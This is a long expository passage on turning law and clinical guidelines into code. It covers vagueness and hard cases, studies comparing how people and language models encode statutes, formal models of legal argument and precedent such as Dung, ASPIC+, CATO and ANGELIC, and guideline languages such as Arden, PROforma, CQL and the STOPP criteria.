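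To test the measure, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on free speech, collected 20 real campus controversies, and had 30 American adults apply each policy. They then checked which automatic methods could predict the human scores. A dictionary that rates words from abstract to concrete was almost useless. Asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked only a little better. In the best method, a model played a panel of different people and judged case after case. Its ranking of the policies correlated at 0.48 with the human ranking, a moderate result from one subject area. The researchers also built a set of policies to separate how clear a policy sounds from how much people disagree about applying it. The direct ratings ranked these policies in nearly the reverse order.

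How vague a text sounds is therefore a poor guide to how much people will disagree when they apply it. But the new measure can't be used to estimate the share of hard cases either. Its scores are meaningful only for comparing policies on the same cases with the same raters. The method also calls for cases that people are likely to argue about, so a policy with a high score could still be easy to apply in ordinary cases.

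The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described legal terms as having a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A lorry is clearly a vehicle, but people can argue about roller skates or a toy car. If "vehicle" were listed as an open-textured word, a count like that of Guitton and colleagues would classify the whole rule as open, even though a park keeper might apply it every day for years without meeting a debatable case.

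Lawyers may overestimate the size of the penumbra because they spend their time on cases that fall within it. Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, argued in the 1980s that easy cases are common but hard to see, since people rarely go to court over them. For example, the US Constitution requires a president to be at least 35, and there is no body of case law on whether 25-year-olds qualify.

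George Priest and Benjamin Klein published an economic model of this selection in 1984. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If both sides think the claimant has a 60% chance of winning, the claimant expects to gain $45,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $75,000. Any settlement between those amounts is better for both. They have no reason to go to trial unless the claimant's estimate of that chance exceeds the defendant's by more than 30 percentage points. A gap that large is unlikely if the facts clearly satisfy the rule or clearly don't, so the disputes that reach a judge tend to be borderline. In the simplest version of the model, claimants win about half of all trials, whatever the law is. Real win rates are often quite different, partly because one side may have more at stake or know more than the other, but the selection effect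 doesn't depend on that prediction.

Both reported cases and counts of vague clauses can therefore make law look harder to automate than it is. A program that decided the core cases and referred the rest to a person might handle most cases even if most clauses contained a vague word. This varies by provision, however. In the German hospital data, routine annual decisions often depended on an exception that required judgment. The only way to find out how many cases a program could decide under a given rule is to sample ordinary applications of it.

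It may also be possible to predict where disputes will arise. Dong and colleagues cite work by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal (2026) on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and a written contract defines what counts as the event. A language model used a checklist to score the contracts for clarity. Given one contract that was later disputed and one that wasn't, the scores would identify the disputed one about three times in four. Someone had to design the checklist for that kind of contract, and a statute would need its own.

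### Why legislators choose vague words

Much vague wording in statutes is deliberate, though some is careless. In Kaplow's economic account, the choice between a detailed rule and a vague standard depends largely on how often people will need to apply the law. Suppose a detailed rule costs $2 million to work out, and each case then costs $100 to decide. A standard costs almost nothing to write, but each case costs $2,100 because people have to argue about what it requires. The rule becomes cheaper after 1,000 cases. Kaplow's example is the disposal of hazardous chemicals. A detailed rule is worth writing for a solvent that many businesses use every day, but for a compound that one laboratory uses once, it is cheaper to require reasonable care and decide what that meant if something goes wrong.

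Software changes this calculation by making rules much easier to apply. That strengthens the case for rules where there are millions of similar decisions, as in tax. Software does little to reduce the work of deciding what the rule for a rare situation should be.

The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott has argued that a precise law can be more arbitrary than a vague one. He discusses the English offence of neglecting a child in a way likely to cause "unnecessary suffering". Parliament could instead have set an age below which nobody may leave a child alone. Any such age would criminalise some careful parents and let some neglectful parents escape liability because their child was just over the limit.

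Legislators who can't agree on a detail may also leave it vague so that they can pass the bill, and let the courts settle the detail. Dong and colleagues tested whether vagueness helps people compromise in four online consultations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. More ambiguous proposals did not win more support from both of the main opposing groups. In a separate British experiment, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" responses and won over hardly anyone who had disagreed. These results are only weak evidence about parliaments, where a few negotiators trade concessions over a whole bill and know they must eventually produce a text.

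### Giving one statute to several people

Two encoders may write different programs from the same statute, even where the legislature tried to be precise. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) gave three legally trained research assistants parts of the Australian Copyright Act to encode in a language based on defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties and exceptions that can handle broken obligations. In the first week, the assistants worked separately for up to seven and a half hours on four exceptions to copyright infringement, including those for research and parody. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on names for the key terms, then separately encoded other sections.

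The researchers divided the number of terms and rules that each pair of encoders shared by the average number the two had written. They did this for the code as submitted and again after tidying it, for example by standardising tenses and removing words like "the".

| | Terms in common | Rules in common |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as submitted | 4% | 0% |
| Week 1, after tidying | 40% | 17% |
| Week 2, as submitted | 58% | 1% |
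| Week 2, after tidying | 85% | 39% |

Much of the very low agreement in the first row came from differences in naming, as the other rows show. Some of the rest came from differences in detail. One assistant made "research or study" a single term, while another split the same material into eight. An encoder can also write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two. Encodings that differ in these ways can still give the same answer in every case. The comparison involved only three people, who encoded different sections each week, so the rise in agreement can't be attributed entirely to the meeting.

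Differences that look equally harmless can affect the outcome. Under section 31(1)(c), the owner of copyright in a literary work "other than a computer program" has an exclusive right over commercial rental. One assistant made "not a computer program" a condition of having the right. Another granted the right and added an exception for computer programs. Witt and colleagues call both versions technically sound, and they give the same result whenever the user specifies the kind of work. But in this logic a rule applies only once all its conditions are established, and an exception has no effect until it is established. If nobody has said whether the work is a computer program, the first version should withhold the right and the second should grant it. Sergot's team faced a similar difference between "not proved" and "proved false" in the rule about abandoned babies.

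Comparing code doesn't show whether any of it is correct. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested correctness by asking 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that tells ordinary people how the law applies to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, and they tended to present the law as stricter than it is. Even the teams with a law student made these mistakes, and the participants didn't notice them.

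This result gives reason for caution about the common advice to put a lawyer on the team, although the study did not test what experienced lawyers could do with more time. Escher and colleagues attribute the result to how the two disciplines reason. They argue that computer scientists learn to follow a closed set of rules, while lawyers learn to weigh purposes and consequences, and that the teams had no good way to combine the two approaches. Burdon and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish computational, legal and regulatory "mindsets", and argue that people's mindsets shape how they interpret the provisions they encode. Errors of this kind also occur in government software. Escher and colleagues mention a Colorado benefits system that asked food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars", a word found in none of the legal texts or official guidance.

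Training and fixed procedures might reduce the variation. In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) held a workshop for people who were going to encode laws and gave them detailed guidelines. For example, coders should keep an adjective with its noun, so that "divorced spouse" becomes one term. For larger projects with several coders, they recommend a shared glossary, which is close to what the Australian assistants produced in their two-hour meeting. They measured errors and working time in experiments, and they give a way to forecast working time from the length of the text, the depth of its references to other provisions, and how well the coder knows the law and the method.

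Their procedure also includes a test in which the coder decides some example cases and compares those decisions with the program's. This should catch slips in the code, but a coder who has misunderstood the law may well make the same mistake in the examples, and then the program will pass. It would be safer to have someone else decide the examples.

### Comparing encodings by their answers

In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) compared encodings by the decisions they produce. They used ten provisions of EU law on subjects such as data protection, consumer contracts, AI and state aid. Each provision leads to a yes-or-no result, such as whether a contract term is unfair. Nine language models each encoded every provision as a tree, with the result at the root, the conditions below it and logical operators such as "and" and "or" connecting them. This produced 90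 encodings, and 360 pairs of encodings of the same provision.

The models had chosen their own terms, so Claude Opus 4.6, one of the nine models, identified which parts of the trees expressed the same legal concept. For each pair of trees, the most detailed concepts found in both became yes-or-no inputs. A SAT solver looked for a combination of inputs on which the two trees gave different results, and the program removed every input that wasn't needed to produce the disagreement. It recorded the remaining combination, excluded it from the search and repeated the process until it had covered every possible disagreement.

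The researchers illustrate this with an invented provision. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It must delete the data if "(a) the retention period has expired; (b) the person has requested erasure", with neither "and" nor "or" between the two. Suppose that encoding A reads this as "or" and encoding B reads it as "and". With *b* for the legal basis, *p* for an expired period and *e* for a request, the organisation may keep the data under these conditions:

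- A: *b* and not (*p* or *e*)
- B: *b* and not (*p* and *e*)

If there is a legal basis, the answers are as follows.

| Period expired? | Erasure requested? | May keep the data under A? | Under B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

The solver would return the two middle rows. A language model can then turn each into a short scenario for a lawyer to judge. For example, a hospital's retention period for a patient's records ran out last month, but the patient never asked for erasure.

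Some of the 360 pairs shared so little structure that there was hardly anything to compare, so they nearly always came out as equivalent. Vernie and Grabmair excluded these, leaving 304 pairs. In about half of those, the two encodings disagreed on at least one combination of inputs, with between one and 58,283 separate patterns of disagreement per pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from the other model in 71% of its pairs and Qwen 3.5 in 32%. These rates don't rank the models by quality, since a model can also differ from the rest by being right.

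Encodings that shared more concepts disagreed about as often as those that shared fewer. The rank correlation between shared structure and the number of disagreements was +0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Graus also reports encodings of Dutch permit rules that were similar in structure but not in outcome. The invented provision shows why, since A and B contain the same concepts in the same places and differ by one word. Reading one encoding beside another and confirming that both cover the same points is therefore a weak check.

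The figure of one half counts pairs of encodings that disagree on at least one combination of facts, however unusual, so it doesn't measure how many cases the models would decide differently. If most cases are easy, two encodings could differ on thousands of combinations and still give the same answer in nearly every real case. The researchers also picked provisions with complicated conditions, and gave the models only the text of the article, without the definitions elsewhere in the same law, official guidance or case law that a lawyer would consult. They could test whether the matching step was consistent, but not whether it was correct. The figure also doesn't show how closely the encodings match one written by experts.

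### Mistakes and real disputes

Vernie and Grabmair turned 148 representative disagreements into stories and examined two of them in detail. One was an encoding mistake and the other a real legal dispute.

The mistake concerned the EU directive on unfair contract terms, which protects consumers from terms they had no chance to negotiate. In the story, a gym manager makes up a clause on the spot that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The customer can't influence the wording, and the manager can't prove it was negotiated. Kimi K2.5 had encoded the directive so that a term counts as "not individually negotiated" only if the business drafted it in advance *and* fails to prove it was negotiated. The gym's clause wasn't drafted in advance, so under that encoding it isn't unfair. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 required only one of the two conditions, so under their encodings it is unfair.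 Vernie and Grabmair conclude that Kimi's version is wrong, because the duty to prove negotiation is there to protect the consumer and isn't an extra condition for the consumer to meet.

The dispute concerned Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans systems that use people's biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or religion. The ban doesn't cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the story, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from people's faces, and the system isn't used to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. Under four models' encodings, this was legal because law enforcement was a separate exception. Under four others, it was illegal because the data also had to be lawfully acquired. The ninth model's encoding didn't contain this choice. Human readers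 disagree about the same sentence. According to Vernie and Grabmair, the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while civil-society groups argue for a narrower reading.

Both disagreements are about how two conditions combine, the kind of ambiguity that Allen wanted drafters to remove in 1957. They look much the same in the code, so software can detect them but can't determine which is a mistake. A lawyer can correct the first by reading the directive and the guidance on it. Better coding won't resolve the second, because the text supports more than one reading.

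A majority vote among models wouldn't reliably separate the two either. It would have given the right answer about the gym, by two to one, and no answer about the police. It can also hide mistakes that several models share. GLM-5.1 gave the right result for the gym, but both it and Kimi had treated the directive's test for terms drafted in advance as part of the definition of "not individually negotiated". Under the directive, terms that meet the test always count as not individually negotiated, but other terms can too. The solver reports only the cases on which two encodings differ, so it can't reveal an error that both contain.

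A programmer who encodes Article 5 before a court has settled the point can choose one reading or, more cautiously, encode both. If both are encoded, the program can give a definite answer when they lead to the same result and send the case to a lawyer when they don't.

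## Can reasoning from precedent and competing arguments be formalised?

A lawyer choosing between two readings of a statute looks for arguments for one and against the other, often in earlier decisions. Researchers in AI and law have tried to formalise this reasoning since the 1970s. Many of their programs take arguments that contradict one another and calculate which can be accepted, rather than deducing one answer from a consistent set of rules.

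In *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues give the example of a stolen bicycle that John bought. One speaker says it belongs to Mary because she was its original owner. The other says it belongs to John because he bought it. The first answers that John didn't buy it in good faith, since he paid only €20. John actually paid €25, but that is still suspiciously little.

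### Working out which arguments survive

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, introduced the standard method for evaluating such an exchange. An argumentation framework is a pair (*AR*, *attacks*), where *AR* is a set of arguments and *attacks* lists which argument attacks which. What the arguments are about makes no difference to the calculation. The bicycle dispute has three:

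- *A*: Mary owns the bicycle because she was its original owner.
- *B*: John owns it because he bought it.
- *C*: John didn't buy it in good faith because he paid only €25.

*A* and *B* attack each other because they name different owners, and *C* attacks *B*.

An argument is acceptable with respect to a set *S* if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of *S* attacks the attacker. Let *F*(*S*) be the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to *S*. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which *F*(*S*) = *S*, and it contains what even a very cautious person should accept. With finitely many arguments, a computer can find it by starting from the empty set and applying *F* until the result stops changing:

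- *F*(∅) = {*C*}, because nothing attacks *C*, while *A* and *B* both have attackers that the empty set can't answer.
- *F*({*C*}) = {*A*, *C*}, because *C* attacks *B*, which is the only attacker of *A*.
- *F*({*A*, *C*}) = {*A*, *C*}, so the calculation stops.

Mary therefore owns the bicycle. Without *C*, the grounded extension would be empty, because *A* and *B* attack each other and no unattacked argument would defeat either. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets whose arguments don't conflict with one another and can together answer every attack on the set. Without *C* there would be two, {*A*} and {*B*}, one for each side's position. The competing readings of Article 5 of the AI Act are in the same deadlock until someone finds an argument that defeats only one of them.

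Dung proved that several earlier systems for reasoning with exceptions, including Reiter's default logic, are special cases of this theory. But somebody still has to supply the arguments and specify which ones attack which others.

### Building arguments from rules

ASPIC+, a framework that Modgil and Prakken describe in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, builds arguments from a set of premises and rules and identifies the attacks between them. Each argument starts from premises and applies rules until it reaches a conclusion. Strict rules, such as "if John is the sole owner, Mary isn't an owner", always hold, while defeasible rules, such as "whoever buys a thing owns it", allow exceptions.

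The bicycle dispute contains all three kinds of attack in ASPIC+. The claim that John paid €25 undermines the argument that he paid €20, because it contradicts a premise. "Mary owns it" rebuts "John owns it", because it contradicts a conclusion that rests on a defeasible rule. John's bad faith undercuts the argument for his ownership, because it shows that the rule about buyers doesn't apply to this purchase. It doesn't show that anyone else owns the bicycle.

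ASPIC+ also uses a ranking of arguments. In the usual version, an undermining or rebutting attack fails if its target ranks higher than the attacker, while an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of rank. The program then applies Dung's method to the attacks that succeed. Suppose John paid a fair price and suspected nothing, so *C* no longer applies. *A* and *B* still rebut each other, and who gets the bicycle depends on how they rank.

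Value-based argumentation, which Trevor Bench-Capon proposed in 2003, derives the ranking from the purposes the arguments serve. It labels each argument with a value, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. Here *A* is labelled with the protection of property and *B* with the protection of trade. When an honest buyer has bought stolen goods, English law usually favours the original owner and Italian law usually favours the buyer. A program would therefore be correct to accept *A* under the English ranking and *B* under the Italian one.

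The calculation can't supply that ranking. But judges aren't free to choose their own, because earlier decisions have already settled some of the conflicts between values. How much this helps depends on how many new cases those decisions cover, and researchers needed a formal way to compare cases to measure that.

### Cases as sets of factors

The most influential way of comparing cases began with HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built in the 1980s. It constructed arguments about American trade-secret cases, in which a company sues someone for taking or misusing confidential information. HYPO described these cases with 13 dimensions, such as the number of outsiders to whom the company had disclosed its secret. Its successor, CATO, a teaching program for law students, used 26 factors, 13 favouring each side.

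A factor is a recurring pattern of fact that favours one side. In a trade secret case, the plaintiff has a stronger claim if it took security measures or if the defendant bribed an employee, and a weaker one if it told outsiders the secret or if competitors could reverse-engineer the product. The absence of a factor usually helps neither side. For example, a plaintiff gains little from keeping the secret from outsiders, because courts expect a company to guard its secrets.

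Factors are simpler than dimensions, but using them requires deciding where on a dimension the facts begin to favour one side. For example, telling three trusted suppliers a secret may not count as a disclosure to outsiders, but telling thirty probably does. Bench-Capon (2017) points out in *HYPO'S Legacy* that the analyst who prepares the cases makes this decision, so it is no longer part of the argument.

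CATO argued in three steps, which Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, illustrates with a case about bribery. The plaintiff had taken security measures, but it had told outsiders and the product was open to reverse engineering. The argument runs as follows:

1. The plaintiff cites a precedent in which another plaintiff had also taken security measures and told outsiders, and won.
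2. The defendant distinguishes that precedent. The earlier defendant had used deception, and nobody could have reverse-engineered the earlier product.
3. The plaintiff plays down both differences. Bribery is as improper as deception, and the earlier plaintiff had a comparable weakness because its information was available elsewhere.

CATO used a hierarchy of factors to show which replies were plausible. For example, bribery can substitute for deception because both come under "improper means", but a strong security system can't. The program left the student to decide whether the plaintiff's reply was good enough to win.

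### When a precedent binds

The philosopher John Horty's reason model is a precise account of when a court must follow a precedent. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) represents a precedent as a triple (*s*, *X*, *x*), where *s* is the set of factors in the case, *x* is the side that won, and *X* is the court's reason, a set of factors in *s* that all favour the winner.

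The decision shows that *X* outweighs all the loser's factors in *s* taken together. Adding more of the winner's factors to *X*, or removing some of the loser's, can only strengthen the winner's position. A later decision must not reverse any of these preferences. The precedent therefore binds a new case if that case contains every factor in *X* and no factor for the losing side that was absent from the precedent. In Horty's stricter result model, *X* includes all the winner's factors, so a precedent binds fewer cases.

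Suppose that a past case had one factor for the plaintiff, *p*₁ (say, "took security measures"), and one for the defendant, *d*₁ (say, "told outsiders"). If the plaintiff won because of *p*₁, the court established that {*p*₁} outweighs {*d*₁}.

In a new case with *p*₁, *p*₂ and *d*₁, the plaintiff must win, because this plaintiff has everything the earlier one had plus *p*₂, which might be bribery. A case with *p*₁, *d*₁ and *d*₂, where *d*₂ might be the possibility of reverse engineering, is open because no court has yet decided whether security measures outweigh both weaknesses. A judge may find for the defendant, but must include *d*₂ in the reason, because relying on *d*₁ alone would contradict the precedent.

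These four factors can form nine combinations in which each side has at least one factor. The precedent decides two of them.

| | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | *d*₁ and *d*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₁ | Plaintiff | Open | Open |
| *p*₂ | Open | Open | Open |
| *p*₁ and *p*₂ | Plaintiff | Open | Open |

The next decision may settle more, depending on the result and the reason. If a court decides the case with *p*₁, *d*₁ and *d*₂ for the plaintiff because of *p*₁, precedent will determine six of the nine combinations. If it decides for the defendant because of *d*₂, precedent will determine only four. Precedent does constrain the ranking, then, but in the open cases the judge creates part of it. (The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have denied that judges have a free choice even there.)

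The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. In *Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) calculate that CATO's 26 factors allow 67,108,864 comparisons between a set of plaintiff factors and a set of defendant factors. Of those with at least one factor on each side, the precedent about *p*₁ and *d*₁ would decide 4,096. However, most combinations will never come to court, and in HYPO only four or five dimensions typically applied to a case, so a test on real cases is more informative. When researchers used HYPO to predict the results of 186 decided trade-secret cases, it made no prediction in 50 (27%) and was right in 127 of the other 136.

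Precedents can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example of two decisions that require opposite results in the same new case. A lawyer would then ask which court was higher and which decision came later, so a formal model has to include courts and dates as well as factors.

### Dividing a case into issues

Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue that the reason model leaves too many cases open because it treats each case as a single bundle of factors. One of their examples is *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. Mason's product was unique, and the distillery knew the recipe was confidential. But competitors could have worked it out, and Mason had disclosed it in negotiations.

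In one earlier case, the uniqueness of a product outweighed the possibility of reverse engineering. In another, the defendant's knowledge that information was confidential outweighed its disclosure in negotiations. If we compare whole cases, neither precedent binds the court in *Mason*, because each lacks one of the two factors that favour the distillery. But the precedents concern separate issues. To win, a plaintiff must show that the information was valuable and kept secret, and that the defendant either obtained it by improper means or used it in breach of confidence. One precedent settles whether Mason's recipe was valuable and the other whether there was a confidential relationship, so together they decide the case for Mason.

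This is closer to how courts use precedents, but it depends on an accurate reading of what each court decided. Bench-Capon and Atkinson's model attributes the finding on value in *Mason* to the product's uniqueness, although they acknowledge that the judgment suggests the court relied on Mason's security measures. Bench-Capon adopts that second reading and adds security measures to the factors relevant to value, so that the model fits the decision. The correction seems sensible, but *X*, the reason on which the whole calculation depends, still comes from a person's interpretation of a judgment.

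### How well hand-built models predict decisions

Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley used the same division into issues in a program called Issue-Based Prediction (IBP). IBP uses fixed rules to combine the issues into a result, and uses factors and precedents to decide the issues that the parties dispute. Researchers later developed ANGELIC, a method for turning an area of law into a tree. The result is at the root, with issues below it, then factors, and, in later versions, questions for the user at the bottom. Each node has its own conditions for acceptance and a default if none of them applies.

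| Program | Area of law | Cases | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYPO | US trade secrets | 186 | 127 | 50 |
| IBP | US trade secrets | 186 | 170 | 1 |
| ANGELIC, first version | US trade secrets | 32 | 25 | 0 |
| ANGELIC, after revision | US trade secrets | 32 | 31 | 0 |
| ANGELIC | Car searches without a warrant, US | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| ANGELIC | Right to a fair trial, Europe | 30 | 29 | 0 |

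IBP's 91% is a good result for a program that can explain its answers. A simple statistical method, naive Bayes, reached 86.5% in the same comparison, so most of the predictive information was already in the factors, which people had identified by reading the cases.

The two results for ANGELIC on trade secrets show how much its developers contributed. The first version often failed because it let the possibility of reverse engineering defeat the plaintiff automatically. The developers reread the decisions and added exceptions, which raised the score from 25 to 29 out of 32. They gained two more cases by changing the factors recorded for them. The judgments support all these changes, but the developers made them after seeing which predictions were wrong, and then tested the model on the same cases. The final score therefore shows that the model can represent those decisions, but it is weak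 evidence of how the model would do on new ones.

The model of car searches failed on *California v. Acevedo* (1991) because it followed a rule from the US Supreme Court's earlier decisions about searching containers in cars, and the court abandoned that rule in *Acevedo*. Encoding the precedents better wouldn't have helped, since the court's purpose was to change them.

Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, used ANGELIC to model Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. They built the model from guides for lawyers and tested it on 30 new cases, half of which were violations. It got 29 right. They report 97% accuracy when ten cases from an earlier test are included, compared with 84% on Article 6 cases for a machine-learning program from 2016.

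However, the two programs had different tasks. The machine-learning program worked from the text of the judgment, whereas Collenette and colleagues read each judgment and entered the factors themselves. Users of their model have to answer questions such as whether the defendant was prevented from seeing a lawyer, and the model gives no guidance on how to answer them. Its only wrong prediction, in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, resulted from one incorrect factor. The model predicts no violation unless the factors show one, which is how it got the right result in all 15 cases without a violation.

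Both programs also had the advantage of working from judgments, which courts write after reaching a decision, partly to justify it. Forecasting is harder. JURI Says, a machine-learning system mentioned by Collenette and colleagues, originally scored between 70% and 85% on past cases from the same court, but was only 55.9% accurate over a year of predicting new cases as they came up. Nobody has tested the ANGELIC model in a comparable way, and a lawyer answering its questions before the judgment might well answer some of them differently from the court.

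Atkinson, Collenette and Bench-Capon acknowledge that the questions in their early tool for the Convention required considerable expertise. With a specialist's help, the team then built a tool for a more formal task, deciding whether the court will hear an application. The court rejects about 90% of applications at this stage, some for reasons as simple as a missed deadline. Most of the 14 lawyers who tried the tool thought it would save them time. But the court must also decide at this stage whether an application is "manifestly ill-founded", which a program can't determine just by checking dates.

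The ranking of values is easier to automate than the factors, at least in part. Grabmair's VJAP program, described in *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes*, represents the values behind trade-secret law and how facts affect them. It learns numerical weights from past cases and uses them to balance the values in a new one. On a limited set of cases, it predicted outcomes about as well as common machine-learning methods. Because the weights come from court decisions, the program partly avoids the objection that programmers choose the ranking. People still have to decide which values to include and which facts bear on them, and a weight that fits past decisions may be wrong for a case that no court has faced.

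### Adding language models

Language models could take over much of the reading that analysts did for these systems. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) looks for CATO's 26 factors in the internal activity of three open models as they process short passages. Simple detectors picked out every factor in every model. Given one passage with a factor and one without, a detector scored the passage with the factor higher 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the factor. The researchers controlled the wording of these passages, so the task was easier than finding a factor in a long judgment where the parties dispute the facts. Detecting a factor inside a model also doesn't show that the model relies on it when deciding a case.

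Other researchers test whether language models can argue from factors they are given. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) does this with CATO's hierarchy and finds that longer reasoning doesn't reliably help. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) doesn't require anyone to assign factors to the precedents beforehand. That would save a lot of work, since analysts had to read 148 cases for CATO alone, but it would also remove the fixed list of factors that lets a person check why the program treats two cases as alike.

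Software could also use a formal model of precedent to check a language model's decisions. If the language model decided for the defendant in a case with *p*₁ and *d*₁, the software could prove that the decision contradicts the precedent. If *d*₂ were also present, the software would have to accept a decision for the plaintiff, or one for the defendant that relied on *d*₂. A language model that wrongly found *d*₂ in the facts could therefore depart from the precedent and still pass the check.

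## How much of a clinical guideline can a computer execute?

Professional bodies publish clinical guidelines, so doctors seldom have to reconstruct their rules from past decisions, as lawyers do with precedent. A guideline reviews the evidence on a disease and recommends how to manage it. The simplest recommendations consist of a condition and an action, such as "if the patient is having a heart attack, give aspirin". Many recommendations also include ratings of their strength and of the quality of the evidence. The condition and action closely resemble a line of code, and researchers have been trying to run guidelines on computers since at least the 1980s.

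### Languages for guidelines

Arden Syntax, which dates from 1989, is a language for encoding single decisions. Each rule is a separate module that specifies which event starts it, which data it reads, what logic it applies and what it does. For example, a module might run whenever the laboratory files a potassium result, and page the doctor if the result is low and the patient takes digoxin, a heart drug that is dangerous when potassium is low. Hospitals can reuse each other's logic, but they usually have to rewrite the data queries because they store potassium results differently. Programmers write the local part of each query inside curly braces, so the need to rewrite it at every site became known as the "curly braces problem".

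Most treatment involves more than one decision, and three languages from the 1990s represent it as a plan carried out over time. The Guideline Interchange Format (GLIF) is a flowchart of decisions, actions and patient states. PROforma has plans, decisions, actions and requests for information, and its decisions list arguments for and against each option, much as the models of legal argument do. Asbru focuses on timing and purpose. It can set the earliest and latest times for a treatment to start and finish, the conditions for suspending or abandoning it, and the plan's intention, such as keeping a substance in the blood below a toxic level. Some of these languages are still in use. *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge* describes a PROforma version of COVID-19 guidance that the *BMJ* group published in March 2020.

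None of them became a common format. Much current work uses standards from Health Level Seven (HL7), an organisation that defines how health systems exchange data. Its Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) standard specifies how software represents records such as prescriptions and laboratory results, and its Clinical Quality Language (CQL) expresses conditions on those records. HL7's *Clinical Practice Guidelines* combines the two into a format for whole guidelines.

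One argument for a shared format is that it would reduce duplicated work. Michaels points out in *Adapting Clinical Guidelines for the Digital Age* that the United States has more than 500 vendors of electronic health records, so the same guideline could be translated hundreds of times before more than 6,000 hospitals adapt it to their own routines. Three assistants who encoded the Australian Copyright Act produced different rules, and there is no reason to expect 500 companies to be more consistent. The hope is that one group will work with the guideline's authors to produce a faithful version for everyone else to use.

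### One rule at four levels

HL7 places guidelines on a continuum with four levels: narrative text, semi-structured material such as flowcharts, structured logic that different hospitals can share, and software running in a particular hospital.

The rule about metformin and kidney function can be followed through all four. It appears in STOPP, a European list of prescriptions that are potentially inappropriate for people aged 65 and over. (A companion list, START, covers treatments that doctors may have wrongly left out. Version 2 of the lists, from 2015, has 80 STOPP criteria and 34 START criteria.)

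| Level | The metformin rule | What the encoder has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrative | An entry in a list of drugs to avoid: metformin, if eGFR is below 30 | Nothing |
| 2. Semi-structured | A flowchart leading from age, drug and kidney function to advice to stop | Who gets the advice, and whether a new prescription, a new blood test or both should start the check |
| 3. Structured | Coded logic | Codes for every product that contains metformin, including combination tablets; codes for acceptable eGFR tests; how old a result may be |
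| 4. Executable | An alert in one hospital's software | Links to the hospital's own codes, the alert's place on the screen, and what happens if the doctor dismisses it |

In simplified CQL, the third level might look like this:

```
define "Recent eGFR":
  Last([Observation: "eGFR tests"] O
    where O.effective during Interval[Today() - 12 months, Today()]
    sort by effective)

define "Metformin alert":
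  AgeInYears() >= 65
    and exists [MedicationRequest: "Metformin products"]
    and "Recent eGFR".value < 30 'mL/min/{1.73_m2}'
```

The age limit, the drug, the number and its unit come from STOPP. The encoder supplied the twelve months and the contents of the lists "eGFR tests" and "Metformin products".

An encoder can also easily overlook the decision about how to handle a missing test. If the patient has had no eGFR test in the past year, the last line is neither true nor false, so the alert doesn't appear. The alert is also absent for a patient with healthy kidneys, so the doctor sees no difference between the two. The rule about abandoned babies in the British Nationality Act raised a similar problem. An encoder could add a second rule that prompts the doctor to order a test, but the metformin criterion doesn't require one.

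A pharmacist and a programmer could probably settle all of this fairly quickly, but other rules require medical decisions. STOPP also warns against giving common anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients with "severe hypertension or severe heart failure", and somebody has to choose the blood pressure at which hypertension becomes severe. Even the metformin rule is worded differently in different lists. According to *Ability to detect potentially inappropriate prescribing in older patients*, another screening tool, PIM-Check, recommends withholding the drug from hospital patients with diabetes who are in "unstable conditions", among other situations. No standard code identifies those patients. When Huibers, Sallevelt and colleagues turned the two lists into software rules in *Conversion of STOPP/START version 2 into coded algorithms for software implementation* (2019), they needed a formal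 consensus procedure among several professions to agree on what the ambiguous criteria meant.

### Decidable and executable

Richard Shiffman, a doctor and informatician at Yale, and colleagues devised two tests that identify this kind of problem before anyone starts to program. A recommendation is decidable if its conditions are clear enough that "reasonable practitioners would agree when the recommendation should be applied" (*GLIA dimensions and their characteristics, including example items*). It is executable if it is clear what to do once it applies. "If eGFR is below 30, adjust treatment appropriately" is decidable but not executable, while "If the patient seems frail, halve the dose" is executable but not decidable.

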